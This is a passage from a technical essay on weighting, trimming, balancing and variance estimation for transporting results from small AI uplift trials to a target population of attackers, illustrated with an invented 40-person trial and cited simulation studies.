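| Nine tenths of the way | 5.4 | 31.2 |

In a small trial, neighboring weights can be far apart, so different definitions of a percentile can give very different cutoffs. An analysis plan that specifies only "the 90th percentile" therefore allows almost any result between the unweighted and the fully weighted estimate. In a sample of 500, neighboring weights are usually close together and the definition hardly matters.

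Weights based on several traits cause a related problem, because one extreme weight can largely determine the percentile used to cap it. Suppose the largest weight in an arm of 20 is 27 and the next is 4.5, as could happen in the earlier example with three traits. Under R's definition, the 99th percentile is 22.7 and the 95th is 5.6. Capping at the 99th percentile barely limits the largest weight, while capping at the 95th reduces it by almost 80%.

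### Cutoffs on the probability of taking part

The best-known trimming rule comes from *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009). It discards everyone whose propensity score, the estimated probability of receiving the treatment given a person's covariates, is below 0.1 or above 0.9. The people who remain approximate the subgroup whose average effect a study can estimate most precisely.

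An earlier working paper, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), presents this as a change of question. It applies the method to a well-known job-training dataset in which the trainees differed greatly from the comparison group. The method dropped 2,363 of the 2,675 people. The paper estimates that this cut the variance by a factor of 160,000, because the data contained almost no information about the effect in the full population.

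In a randomized trial, everyone has the same probability of getting the AI, so the rule would drop nobody. To use it for a transported estimate, an analyst has to apply it to the probability of taking part in the trial. Chan and colleagues did this with the 54 Indiana schools. Restricting the target to schools with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 halved the standard errors of some estimators but did not improve others. They warn that the remaining schools may be hard to describe to policymakers, and that the result may not answer the original question.

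An uplift trial has no list of real attackers like the Indiana list of schools. If the analyst combines the 40 participants with $m$ generated profiles, the estimated probability of taking part is $4/(4+0.6m)$ for near-threshold people and $36/(36+0.4m)$ for novices. With fewer than 10 profiles, the rule drops the novices because their scores are above 0.9. With 10 to 60 it keeps everyone, with more than 60 it drops the near-threshold people, and with more than 810 it drops the novices too. The 1,000 profiles from the first section would leave no participants. Because $m$ is arbitrary, the 0.1 cutoff has no meaning here.

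Other rules compare the groups directly. *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies*, a July 2026 study, describes a two-step method by Stürmer and colleagues that first removes people whose scores fall outside the range both groups share. In the invented trial, this step would remove nobody because both profiles appear in both arms. Overlap weights, covered in the next section, reduce extreme weights gradually and need no cutoff.

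Crump and colleagues suggest that trimming may suit studies of whether a treatment harms or benefits at least some group. An uplift trial could be such a study if it tests whether AI substantially helps any group of attackers. But in the invented trial, trimming leaves only the novices, who probably gain the least. A precise estimate of 5.6 points for them would not show that near-threshold attackers gain little.

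### Fixed and data-driven caps

According to Bembom and van der Laan, the most common approach in 2008 was to cap weights at a fixed number such as 10 or 20. In the invented trial, neither cap would affect the weights of 6 and 0.44. But with 1,000 attacker profiles, the inverse odds for the same participants are 150 and 11.1. Capping those weights at 20 would reduce the estimate to 13 points, and capping them at 10 would make them all equal and reduce the estimate to 10 points. A fixed cap is meaningless unless the analyst specifies the scale, for example by first dividing the weights by their average.

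Another rule they describe sets the cap at 10% or 20% of the sample size. With 20 people per arm, the cap would be 2 or 4, and the estimate would be 20 or 28 points. Using the full sample of 40, the cap would be 4 or 8, and the estimate would be 28 or 32 points. The rule adjusts for sample size but not for how much uplift differs between the groups.

Bembom and van der Laan instead estimate the mean squared error for each possible cap and choose the cap with the lowest one. They estimate the variance part of that error from the data and the weights, and the bias part by using a second model, which predicts outcomes, to calculate how far each cap would move the estimate. In simulations with 100, 500 and 2,500 people, their method typically reduced the error by 1% to 15% compared with simpler caps. When the outcome model was badly wrong, however, the method did worse than leaving the weights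 alone. In one case with 2,500 people, its mean squared error was about 20 times as large.

In the invented trial, a simple version of this method would put the estimated $D$ of 44 points into the formula for $s^*$, giving a cap of 1.8 and an uplift estimate of 19 points. The next table shows what happens if the number of near-threshold successes with AI changes.

| Near-threshold successes with AI | Estimated D | Chosen cap | Uplift with that cap | Uplift without a cap |
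|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | −6 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 of 2 | 44 | 1.8 | 19 | 32 |
| 2 of 2 | 94 | 3.7 | 51 | 62 |

One person's result still moves the estimate by 14 or 32 points, partly because it also determines the cap. The method tends to overestimate $D^2$, because squaring a noisy estimate adds its variance on average. Subtracting that variance gives 0.198 − 0.278, which is negative. An analyst who made this correction would treat $D$ as zero and not weight at all, which gives an estimate of 10 points. Two reasonable versions of the same rule therefore give 19 and 10 points.

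Newer methods are more sophisticated, but they have been tested on far larger samples. *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect* (2026) found that the best truncation level changed with sample size, and it proposes a rule that adapts the level to the data. With 500 people, the rule performed about as well as one fixed level. With 2,000, the rule's mean squared error averaged 0.043, compared with 0.061 for that fixed level.

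### Correcting the bias from trimming

Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, trim the most extreme weights, then estimate what the trimming removed and add it back. To do this, they fit a local regression of the outcome on the probability that determines the weight, among people with low probabilities, and use it to predict the trimmed group's average outcome. They choose the probability below which to trim by balancing squared bias against variance, and this threshold must shrink toward zero as the sample grows. They reject a fixed threshold unless the analyst is willing to treat the result as answering a different question.

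The correction works best when probabilities vary smoothly, so that people just above the threshold are informative about those just below it. The invented trial has only two profiles, so a straight line fitted to their success rates passes through both, and its prediction for people near the threshold is their observed success rate. The correction would then add back exactly what trimming removed, and the estimate would return to 32 points.

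If the regression used only the novices, it would have to extrapolate to people unlike any of them. Ma and Wang warn that such extrapolation can be unreliable when many observations from one group have probabilities at or near zero. Their method also measures uncertainty by repeating the analysis on small subsamples. If the subsample size were set as in their simulations, an arm of 20 would have subsamples of 6, and nearly half of them would contain no near-threshold participant.

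### Choosing a cap before seeing the results

The choice of cap can change a trial's conclusion. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards at an uplift of 20 points. In the invented trial, the estimate exceeds 20 points only if the cap is above about 1.9. Lee and colleagues warn that analysts could use caps to "artificially achieve a desired result", and Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, say that arbitrary thresholds leave room for cherry-picking.

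Capping weights can change a study's main result even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. When Bembom and van der Laan applied their method to a study of exercise and mortality in older people, truncation made a nonsignificant result statistically significant. They used a rule to set the cap, but an analyst free to try several caps could have produced the same change on purpose.

The weights depend only on the covariates and the threat model, so the analyst can choose a cap without looking at the outcomes. Crump and colleagues make the same point about their trimming rule. The analyst can calculate the ESS and the near-threshold share for every cap before anyone scores the tasks. Choosing the cap at that stage rules out data-driven caps of the kind Bembom and van der Laan propose, unless the analysis plan specifies the whole procedure in advance.

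If researchers fix the cap as a number before recruitment, the population their estimate applies to will depend on who signs up. With a cap of 3 and near-threshold people split evenly between the arms, those people would have 27% of the weight if two signed up, 43% if four did and 60% if eight did. It seems better to specify the lowest near-threshold share that the researchers would accept, such as 40%, and calculate the cap from that. They would then be openly choosing a second threat model, which readers can judge like the first.

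Researchers can also report the estimate for a range of caps. For example, *Association between asthma and juvenile idiopathic arthritis in children* gives odds ratios of 2.10 with the original weights, 2.22 after trimming at the 1st and 99th percentiles and 2.18 with a cap of 30. The ESS it gives for each was between about 28,000 and 35,000, so the estimates barely differed. Reports of uplift trials should also give the near-threshold share at each cap, so that readers know which population each estimate describes.

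Agreement across caps can be misleading, however, because comparing caps shows only how much the choice of cap matters and doesn't measure sampling error. If the near-threshold participant who succeeded with AI had failed, the uplift estimate would be 5 points with equal weights and 2 with full weights, and any cap would give a result in between. These estimates would be close together, but they would still depend on the same four people.

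### When capping understates the risk

If near-threshold people gain the most from AI, $D$ is positive and every effective cap biases the estimate downward. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* observes that truncation reduces the influence of people who are rare but informative. In an uplift trial, those are the people who most resemble the attackers of concern. (If novices gained more, capping would overstate the uplift instead.)

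Calling an estimate "conservative" can be confusing in a safety assessment. *Estimation of the marginal effect of regular drug use on multiple sclerosis* had some weights above a million, so it calculated results for caps from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile and reported the lowest estimate as the "most conservative". That is a reasonable precaution against exaggerating a link between drug use and disease, but in an AI uplift trial the lowest estimate is the most likely to make a dangerous model look safe.

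Mean squared error treats an estimate that is 20 points too low the same as one that is 20 points too high. If $D$ is 50 points, a cap of 1 has a typical error of 26 points, compared with 31 for full weighting. The cap reduces the error by making large overestimates rare, but it makes large underestimates more common. Under a normal approximation, which is rough for so few people, the chance of overstating uplift by at least 20 points is 1% with the cap and 26% without it, and the chance of understating it by at least 20 points is 50% with the cap and 26% without it.

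An overestimate can also do harm, such as by leading to unnecessary restrictions on a useful model. The right cap therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. Suppose the analyst multiplies the squared error by some factor whenever the estimate is too low. If $D$ is 50, full weighting beats a cap of 1 once that factor exceeds about 2.4. A cap of 3 is easier to defend at that value of $D$, because compared with full weighting it only slightly increases the average penalty for underestimates and greatly reduces the penalty for overestimates. If $D$ is 80, though, full weighting beats even a cap of 3 once the factor exceeds about 2.2.

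## Weighting methods and outcome models that limit extreme weights

Trimming and truncation reduce extreme weights after the analyst computes them. With balancing weights, the analyst instead chooses which features of the target population the weighted trial must match, and a computer searches for the most even weights that achieve this.

### Balancing weights step by step

The one-step weighting of Chattopadhyay and colleagues is a method of this kind. It treats each arm separately. The analyst first chooses which covariate averages to match, such as the near-threshold share or the average years of laboratory experience. The analyst then sets a tolerance for each one, which is how far the weighted average may miss its target. Finally, a computer finds the weights that solve

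$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i w_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big|\sum_i w_i B_k(X_i)-B_k^*\Big|\le\delta_k \ \text{ for every } k,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

Here $B_k(X_i)$ is participant $i$'s value on feature $k$, $B_k^*$ is the target average and $\delta_k$ is the tolerance. The analyst can also rule out negative weights.

The search is needed because many sets of weights can meet the same targets. *Matching-adjusted indirect comparison via a polynomial-based non-linear optimization method* gives an example with four patients whose baseline scores are 2, 3, 4 and 7. The targets are a weighted mean of about 4.3 and a weighted standard deviation of about 1.8. One set of weights meets both with an ESS of 3.1, while another gives the third patient 60% of the total weight and has an ESS of 2.4.

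For normalized weights, ESS is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, so the smallest sum of squares gives the largest ESS. No other weights that meet the same tolerances can do better by Kish's measure. If the analyst matches one covariate exactly and the solution has no negative weights, the best possible ESS is

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{n}{1+d^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the target average and the arm's average, measured in the arm's standard deviations.

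In the invented trial, the arm's near-threshold share is 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the target is 60%. So $d$ is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and the best possible ESS is 20/3.78, or 5.3. Exact balancing changes nothing here because the original weights already achieve this ESS. They give the two near-threshold people 30% of the weight each, which is the most even way to split the required 60%.

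A tolerance does change something, because the computer uses all the slack it gets:

| Tolerance (percentage points) | Near-threshold share | ESS per arm | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5.3 | 32 |
| 5 | 55% | 6.2 | 30 |
| 10 | 50% | 7.2 | 28 |
| 20 | 40% | 10.0 | 23 |

With only two profiles, setting a tolerance is equivalent to capping the weights. A cap of 3, for example, is the same as a tolerance of 17 points. But a tolerance makes explicit how far the weighted population may differ from the threat model. A small tolerance raises ESS only slightly. In a case study, Chattopadhyay and colleagues allowed each weighted average to differ from its target by 0.05 standard deviations. For a 60% share, that is about 2.4 points, which would raise ESS here only to 5.7.

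Tolerances can help more when there are many averages to match. The polynomial paper simulated 100 patients and matched five characteristics, including the spread of most of them. Near-exact matching gave an ESS of 14 or 15, and with the standard method one patient counted 19.4 times as much as the average patient. Looser matching raised ESS to 41 and lowered the largest weight to 9.4 times the average. However, it moved the average age only from 51 to 55, short of the target of 57. The remaining third of the age gap could bias the estimate if age modified the treatment effect.

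### How much balancing helped in simulations

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested one-step weighting on simulated cohorts of 1,000 people, about half of whom joined the study. They compared it with the usual two-step method, which estimates each person's probability of joining the study and of being in a given arm, then multiplies the inverses of the two to get a weight. Over 800 runs of the randomized setting, the one-step method raised effective sample size by 43% on average and cut the root-mean-squared error by 86%.

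The higher ESS explains little of that improvement, since a 43% larger sample alone would reduce the error by only about 16%. The covariates in these simulations explained about 98% of the variation in outcomes without treatment, so weights that made the covariates match also removed most of the noise. In the invented trial, the difference between near-threshold people and novices explains less than 4% of the variation in either arm. Whether a given near-threshold person succeeds is mostly unpredictable, so matching would remove little of the noise.

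The simulated studies also had about 250 people per arm, far more than a few dozen. There are many sets of weights to choose from when 50 people resemble the target, but not when only two do.

Balancing should help a small trial most when the analyst would otherwise fit a logistic model with several covariates, because such a model can produce extreme weights and still miss the target averages. Balancing cannot help when the weights are large only because few participants have an important profile.

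### Entropy balancing

Entropy balancing uses a different measure of evenness. It minimizes $\sum_i w_i\log(n w_i)$, which is zero when the weights are equal and grows as they spread out. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) uses this measure partly because it rules out negative weights. The solution has the form

$$w_i \propto e^{\gamma\cdot x_i},$$

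where $x_i$ holds the covariates to be matched. Inverse-odds weights from a logistic regression have the same form. The logistic regression chooses the coefficients that best predict who is in the trial, whereas entropy balancing chooses the ones that make the weighted averages hit the target.

Matching-adjusted indirect comparison, the method from the NICE appraisals, gives the same weights as entropy balancing. Campbell and Remiro-Azócar (2025) show in *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* that the two methods solve the same optimization problem in different ways.

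Both need only averages from the target population. This suits threat models, because an analyst can enter "60% near-threshold" without generating 1,000 attacker profiles. But averages don't specify which traits occur together. Remiro-Azócar notes that analysts without this information assume the covariates have the same correlations in the target population as in the reweighted trial.

The earlier example with three independent traits, each present in 60% of attackers and 20% of volunteers, shows how much the measure of evenness matters. If every profile appears in the trial as often as expected, entropy balancing gives the same weights as multiplying the ratios for the separate traits. Minimizing the sum of squares (without negative weights) gives different ones:

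| Traits held | Share of target | Entropy balancing: weight | Entropy balancing: share | Least squares: weight | Least squares: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 21.6% | 27 | 21.6% | 11.9 | 9.5% |
| Two | 43.2% | 4.5 | 43.2% | 6.3 | 60.9% |
| One | 28.8% | 0.75 | 28.8% | 0.77 | 29.5% |
| None | 6.4% | 0.125 | 6.4% | 0 | 0% |

Both sets of weights match the three averages exactly. With 40 participants, entropy balancing gives an ESS of 5 and least squares gives 7.6. Least squares gains precision by shifting some weight from people with all three traits to people with two.

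This does no harm if each trait adds a fixed amount to uplift. But if AI adds 60 points for people with all three traits and nothing for anyone else, the true uplift among attackers is 13 points, and the least-squares weights would give about 6. The analyst could also match the share of people with all three traits, but that would bring back a weight of 27.

### When no weights exist

In the earlier sample of 40, nobody has all three traits, 4 people have two, 15 have one and 21 have none. Multiplying the ratios gave an ESS of 11.3, but the weighted shares of the three traits average 49% instead of 60%. Weights that reach 60% must give the four people with two traits at least 80% of the total weight, so ESS can be at most 6.1. Forcing the averages to match therefore reveals a shortage of people with several traits that multiplying the ratios hides.

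Sometimes no weights can match the averages. Josey, Berkowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing*, simulated trials of 200 people that overlapped poorly with the target population. One yes-or-no covariate, for example, was present in 80% of the trial population and 20% of the target. Entropy balancing, applied to each arm separately, found weights that matched the target in only about half of the runs. Adding four irrelevant covariates to a scenario with better overlap cut the success rate to about 65%. Trials with 20 people per arm would presumably fail more often.

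Such a failure is useful because it reveals the poor overlap. *Entropy Balancing for Causal Generalization with Target Sample Summary Information* (2022) suggests accepting approximate balance when exact balance is infeasible. That is reasonable if the remaining imbalances are small, but the analyst should report them, because a wide tolerance can make almost any problem solvable.

### Balancing the two arms

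The earlier variation had three near-threshold people in the AI arm and one in the other arm. With the usual weights, near-threshold people make up 60% of the trial overall, but 70% of the AI arm and 42% of the other arm.

Remiro-Azócar's two-stage method corrects for such chance differences. The first stage estimates each person's probability of being in their arm, given their covariates, even though the true probability is known to be one half. The second stage computes the usual matching weights and divides them by the estimated probabilities. In the example, three of the four near-threshold people are in the AI arm, so each of them gets a weight of 6/0.75, or 8. The one in the other arm gets 6/0.25, or 24. The near-threshold share is then 60% in both arms, as it would be if the analyst had computed the weights separately for each arm.

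Remiro-Azócar tested the method on simulated trials of 140 and 200 people, with three covariates that strongly predicted the outcome and 5,000 datasets per scenario. He also tried truncating weights at the 95th percentile. These are the results for 140 people, where the true effect was zero:

| Method | Standard error, strong overlap | Standard error, poor overlap | Bias, poor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
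| Standard | 0.516 | 0.767 | −0.041 |
| Two-stage | 0.386 | 0.703 | −0.031 |
| Standard, truncated | 0.489 | 0.563 | 0.157 |
| Two-stage, truncated | 0.371 | 0.519 | 0.160 |

When overlap was strong, the second stage cut the standard error by 25%, while truncation made little difference. When overlap was poor, the second stage cut the standard error by only 8%, while truncation cut it by 27% but introduced considerable bias. Combining the two gave the lowest mean squared error in every scenario.

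The two-stage method corrects for differences between the arms but doesn't fix a shortage of people who resemble the target. In the original version of the invented trial, both arms have the same mix of people, so the first stage gives everyone a probability of one half and the estimate stays at 32 points. With the uneven split, the correction makes the comparison fairer but gives 60% of one arm's weight to a single person.

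### Overlap weights

Overlap weighting removes extreme weights by changing the population that the estimate describes. The method was originally used to compare treated and untreated patients, with each treated patient weighted by the probability of having gone untreated and each untreated patient by the probability of having received the treatment. *Arbitrated Indirect Treatment Comparisons* (2025) contrasts the resulting "overlap population" with the combined population that inverse-probability weighting targets.

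To transport a trial result, the analyst can weight each participant by $1-\pi(x)$, where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that a person with that profile is in the trial sample rather than the target sample. These weights cannot exceed one, whereas inverse-odds weights can be extreme because they also divide by $\pi(x)$.

The weighted population then depends on how many attacker profiles the analyst generates, as this table for the invented trial shows:

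| Attacker profiles | Near-threshold share | ESS per arm | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10.0 | 23 |
| 40 | 24% | 16.6 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 20.0 | 10 |

With 1,000 profiles, almost everyone is more likely to be a generated attacker than a volunteer, so the weights are all close to one and the estimate returns to the unweighted 10 points. The ESS is high, but the estimate describes the volunteers rather than attackers.

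In medicine, the overlap population can be interesting in itself. Matsouaka and Zhou identify it with patients for whom doctors are undecided between treatments, and a trial is most useful for those patients. An uplift trial lacks this justification, because a safety assessment is not about people who could plausibly be either volunteers or attackers. *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) adds that the population behind overlap weights can be hard to describe, which makes the estimate difficult to explain to a policymaker.

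Some mismatches also lie outside the measured covariates. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) uses the term "transportable population" for the people to whom a trial's results can extend, and points out that the limits of this population don't depend on what researchers measured. For example, good overlap on skill does not help if no volunteer is as persistent as a determined attacker.

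If the target has to change, the analyst can limit the change to less important covariates. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) describes a method for this. In the example with three traits, the analyst might keep laboratory training at 60% and leave the other two traits as they are among volunteers. The expected ESS would be 20 out of 40, and the population would be easy to understand. But if the other two traits also modify uplift, the estimate would still be wrong for attackers.

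### Outcome models

An outcome model replaces weights with predictions. The analyst fits a model for each arm of how success depends on the covariates, predicts the success rate with and without AI for every profile in the target population, and averages the predictions separately for each condition. Epidemiologists call this G-computation.

An outcome model can be much more precise than weighting. In simulations by Dahabreh and colleagues, with trials of 1,000 to 10,000 people and correctly specified models, the outcome model had the lowest variance, and inverse-probability weighting had substantially higher variance. Some of the outcome model's precision comes from covariates that predict the outcome, and the rest comes from assumptions that let one group's results inform predictions for another.

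In the invented trial, the uplift estimate can depend heavily on those assumptions. A logistic regression that includes AI access and profile, but no interaction between them, assumes that AI multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for everyone. It estimates an uplift of 11 points among attackers. Adding the interaction lets the AI effect differ between profiles and raises the estimate to 32 points. The first model is more stable because the novices largely determine the AI effect for both groups, but it nearly rules out near-threshold people gaining much more than novices.

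A compromise is to shrink the estimated difference between the groups. The difference is 44 points in the trial, and halving it gives an estimated uplift of 21 points among attackers. Giving near-threshold people 35% of the weight would produce the same estimate, so shrinkage in an outcome model can be equivalent to capping the weights. Shrinkage is easier to justify if its amount is based on earlier studies of similar tasks. The estimate then includes outside information, which the analyst should report separately from the information the trial provides.

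Outcome models can also make predictions for people the trial did not include. Suppose an arm contains only 18 novices, six at each skill score of 1, 2 and 3, while attackers have an average score of 8. If a straight line gives an uplift of 2 points at a score of 1 and 10 points at a score of 3, it predicts 30 points at a score of 8. The trial cannot show whether the line continues that far.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues show that a linear regression of this kind is a form of exact balancing that permits negative weights. Here, each person with a score of 1 gets a normalized weight of −0.44 and each person with a score of 3 gets 0.56. Kish's formula then gives an ESS of a third of a participant. The regression still uses extreme weights, but its usual output doesn't display them.

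The standard error of a fitted straight line grows with distance from the data, but its calculation assumes that the true relationship is linear. Campbell and Remiro-Azócar warn that errors in the model are almost impossible to detect in regions without data, and that the variance usually does not reflect the uncertainty of extrapolating. An outcome model is therefore most useful when the trial includes people across the whole range of the target population but chance has left gaps between them. If the trial is missing a whole type of attacker, the model's estimate for that type rests on an assumption that the trial data cannot check.

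### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts with the predictions of an outcome model and uses weights to correct them. For arm $a$, the estimated success rate among attackers is

$$\hat\mu_a=\sum_x p_T(x)\,\hat m_a(x)\;+\;\sum_{i\in a}\tilde w_i\,\big[Y_i-\hat m_a(X_i)\big],$$

where $p_T(x)$ is the target share of profile $x$, $\hat m_a(x)$ is the predicted success rate and $\tilde w_i$ is the normalized weight. The first term is the outcome model's answer. The second is the weighted average of its errors among the participants. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either the outcome model or the model behind the weights is correct.

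This protects against bias but not against a shortage of people. Josey and colleagues compared several methods on a continuous outcome. The table gives the mean squared errors for trials of 200 people and target samples of 1,000:

| Method | Baseline | Poor overlap | Wrong outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-odds weighting | 2.04 | 4.80 | 1.66 |
| Entropy balancing, whole trial | 1.18 | 3.17 | 0.87 |
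| Entropy balancing, each arm | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Outcome model | 0.14 | 0.24 | 2.87 |
| Doubly robust | 0.18 | 0.49 | 2.87 |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | 0.18 | 3.10 | 1.14 |

Targeted maximum likelihood, another doubly robust method, uses the weights to adjust the outcome model's predictions. When overlap was poor, its error was about 13 times that of the outcome model alone. When the outcome model was wrong, the standard doubly robust estimator had a bias of −0.22, compared with −1.45 for the outcome model alone, but the two had the same mean squared error. Entropy balancing in each arm did well throughout, although its poor-overlap figure can include only the runs in which it found a solution, roughly half of the total. All the methods were biased when the analyst left out an effect modifier.

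Entropy balancing has a limited form of double robustness even without an outcome model. According to Campbell and Remiro-Azócar, it is also correct in large samples if the outcome is a linear function of the matched covariates. Success rates are seldom linear in the covariates because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so Campbell and Remiro-Azócar add a logistic outcome model. In their simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, the combination was more precise than weighting alone and about as precise as the outcome model alone.

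In the invented trial, however, the correction cancels the outcome model's contribution. The logistic regression without an interaction gives 11 points, and the weighted errors add back the other 21. The two near-threshold people in each arm also have 60% of the weight in the correction, so changing one of their results still moves the estimate by 30 points.

### Why the methods agree in the invented trial

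The model with an interaction is saturated, meaning that it has a separate success rate for every combination of arm and profile. Its predictions are the observed success rates, so its estimate for arm $a$ is

$$\hat\mu_a = 0.6\,\bar Y_{a,\text{near-threshold}} + 0.4\,\bar Y_{a,\text{novice}}.$$

Weighting gives the same expression, because it divides 60% of the weight equally among the near-threshold people and 40% equally among the novices. The doubly robust correction is zero because the average error within each group is zero. So the original weights, exact balancing, entropy balancing, the saturated outcome model and the doubly robust estimator all give an uplift of 32 points.

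Agreement between methods can be reassuring in a richer dataset. Dahabreh and colleagues applied several of them to the heart surgery trial, and all gave estimates of ten-year mortality among eligible patients of about 18% with surgery and 20% without it. They took this as a sign that the result didn't depend on the choice of model. The estimates could have disagreed, because the models used seven covariates and relied on different assumptions.

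In the invented trial, the five methods must give the same result, so an uplift report that listed all five as robustness checks would be repeating one calculation. Comparing methods is more informative when they make different assumptions. For example, the estimate is 11 points without an interaction and 32 with one, so it depends heavily on whether near-threshold people gain more from AI, and only four participants provide evidence about that.

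## Standard errors and confidence intervals after weighting

The standard error is the usual measure of how far chance could have moved a transported estimate. It is roughly how much the estimate would vary if researchers repeated the trial with new participants. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials. The interval's coverage is the percentage of trials in which it actually does.

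This procedure has two weaknesses when two people hold 60% of an arm's weight. The multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the estimate is normally distributed, but the average of two pass-or-fail results can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The analyst also has to estimate how variable near-threshold results are from the same two people who largely determine the arm's success rate.

### Three standard errors for one result

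If both near-threshold participants with AI had succeeded, both without AI had failed, and the novices' results were unchanged, uplift would be 100 points among near-threshold people and 5.6 points among novices. The transported uplift would then be 62 points.

One way to get a standard error is to measure the variation within each group. A group's success rate $p$ has an estimated variance of $p(1-p)$ divided by the number of people. This is zero for both near-threshold pairs, because everyone in each pair had the same result. Only the novices contribute:

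$$0.6^2\,(0+0)+0.4^2\left[\frac{0.222\times 0.778}{18}+\frac{0.167\times 0.833}{18}\right]\approx 0.0028.$$

The square root is 0.053, so the standard error is 5 points.

The sandwich formula with fixed weights instead measures how far each person's result is from the weighted success rate of the whole arm, which is 68.9% with AI and 6.7% without it. The two arms contribute

$$2(0.30)^2(0.311)^2+4(0.022)^2(0.311)^2+14(0.022)^2(0.689)^2\approx 0.0209,$$

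$$2(0.30)^2(0.067)^2+3(0.022)^2(0.933)^2+15(0.022)^2(0.067)^2\approx 0.0021.$$

They sum to 0.0230, for a standard error of 15 points.

The analyst can also ignore the observed variation and give every result the largest possible variance of 0.25, as in the earlier comparison of caps:

$$2\times 0.25\left[\frac{0.6^2}{2}+\frac{0.4^2}{18}\right]\approx 0.0944.$$

This gives a standard error of 31 points.

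| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Variation within groups | 5 | 52 to 73 |
| Sandwich, fixed weights | 15 | 32 to 92 |
| Largest possible variance | 31 | 2 to 122 |

The within-group formula fails here because two matching results are very weak evidence that everyone in the group would get the same result. If the true success rate were 50%, a pair would match half the time. In a trial with thousands of participants, this formula would be the best of the three.

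The sandwich estimate is larger because its formula counts the difference between near-threshold participants and novices as noise, even though the weights fix the near-threshold share at 60%. This has little to do with the uncertainty described above. About three quarters of the estimated variance comes from the two near-threshold successes in the AI arm, whose results differ from the arm's average because novices succeed less often.

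In the original trial, one of the two near-threshold people with AI failed, and the estimate is 32 points, with a within-group standard error of 22 points and a sandwich standard error of 23. If that person had succeeded, the estimate would be 62 points and the standard errors would be 5 and 15, so the more extreme result would also look more precise.

We can calculate the coverage of these intervals by going through every possible trial result. Suppose AI raises the success rate of near-threshold people from 10% to 50%, and novices succeed 20% of the time with or without AI. The true transported uplift is 24 percentage points. The within-group interval contains it in about 55% of trials, the sandwich interval in about 60%, and the interval with the largest possible variance in about 99%. If AI makes no difference and near-threshold people succeed half the time, the coverage rates are 86%,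 87% and 95%.

The largest-variance method does best in both cases, but it usually gives a very wide interval. However, it depends only on the weights, so researchers can calculate it before anyone attempts a task.

### Coverage in larger simulated trials

Rothe (2015), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for Average Treatment Effects under Limited Overlap*, explains why a larger trial may not solve the problem. When covariates sort people into a fixed set of profiles, the error in a standard interval's coverage depends mainly on the number of people in the smallest groups that share a profile and trial arm, and less on the total sample size. A small group affects coverage more if it represents a large share of the population. In the invented trial, one such group has two people and represents 60% of attackers.

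Intervals can be too narrow even with mild weights. In *An evaluation of inverse probability weighting using the propensity score*, Raad and colleagues (2020) simulated randomized trials of 40 to 200 people with a continuous outcome. They compared weighting with adjusting for the same covariates in an ordinary regression. The weights corrected chance differences between the arms of each trial and did not involve a second population.

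The regression intervals had coverage of about 95% at every sample size. Coverage of the weighted intervals was slightly lower in trials with fewer than 150 people and clearly lower in trials with fewer than 100. With 40 people, it was 91% after adjusting for one covariate and 89% after adjusting for four. The weighted estimates had almost no bias, but their standard errors were too small. The weighted intervals also used the normal multiplier of 1.96, while the regression intervals used a slightly larger one, but this difference accounts for less than one percentage point of the gap with 40 people.

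Raad and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real trial of an eczema drug with 60 children. The weighted standard errors were 4% to 5% smaller than those from regression for all three outcomes. They recommend regression for small trials and particularly advise against weighting fewer than 100 people without a small-sample correction.

The weights in that trial were much more even than those in a typical transported estimate. The estimated probabilities of getting the drug ranged from 0.31 to 0.61, so the largest weight in each arm was less than twice the smallest, compared with 13.5 times the smallest in the invented trial. Coverage could therefore be lower than 89% in other reweighted trials of 40 people.

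Simulations that transport results from one population to another also show low coverage, although they involve larger trials. In *Methods for Population Adjustment with Limited Access to Individual Patient Data* (2020), 38 of the 54 coverage rates under poor overlap were significantly below 95%, and 18 of these came from trials of 150 people. In the Remiro-Azócar simulations described earlier, with 140 people and poor overlap, coverage was 90% for the standard method and 92% for the two-stage method.

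A high ESS does not guarantee good coverage either. Austin (2022), in *Bootstrap vs asymptotic variance estimation when using propensity score weighting*, simulated nonrandomized studies of 250 to 10,000 people. With inverse-probability weights, coverage was worst when very few or very many people received the treatment, when ESS was also highest. Austin suspects that the weights had left differences between the groups in these cases.

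### Corrections to the standard error

The sandwich formula tends to underestimate the variance in small samples, partly because each person's result pulls the arm's average toward itself. The simplest correction multiplies the variance by $n/(n-p)$, where $p$ is the number of quantities the model estimates. For an arm with 20 people and one estimated success rate, the factor is 20/19, which raises a standard error of 15 points by less than half a point.

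A stronger correction accounts for each person's influence by dividing their squared difference by $1-\tilde w_i$ or $(1-\tilde w_i)^2$, where $\tilde w_i$ is their normalized weight. For a near-threshold participant with 30% of the weight, the second version roughly doubles their contribution to the variance. The standard error rises to 18 points with the first version and 21 with the second, still well below 31.

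These corrections can work well when many people contribute. *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) gives coverage of roughly 85% without a correction and 94% with one for a trial of 37 participants. But each participant contributed about 210 randomized decisions, which provide much more information than one pass-or-fail result per person.

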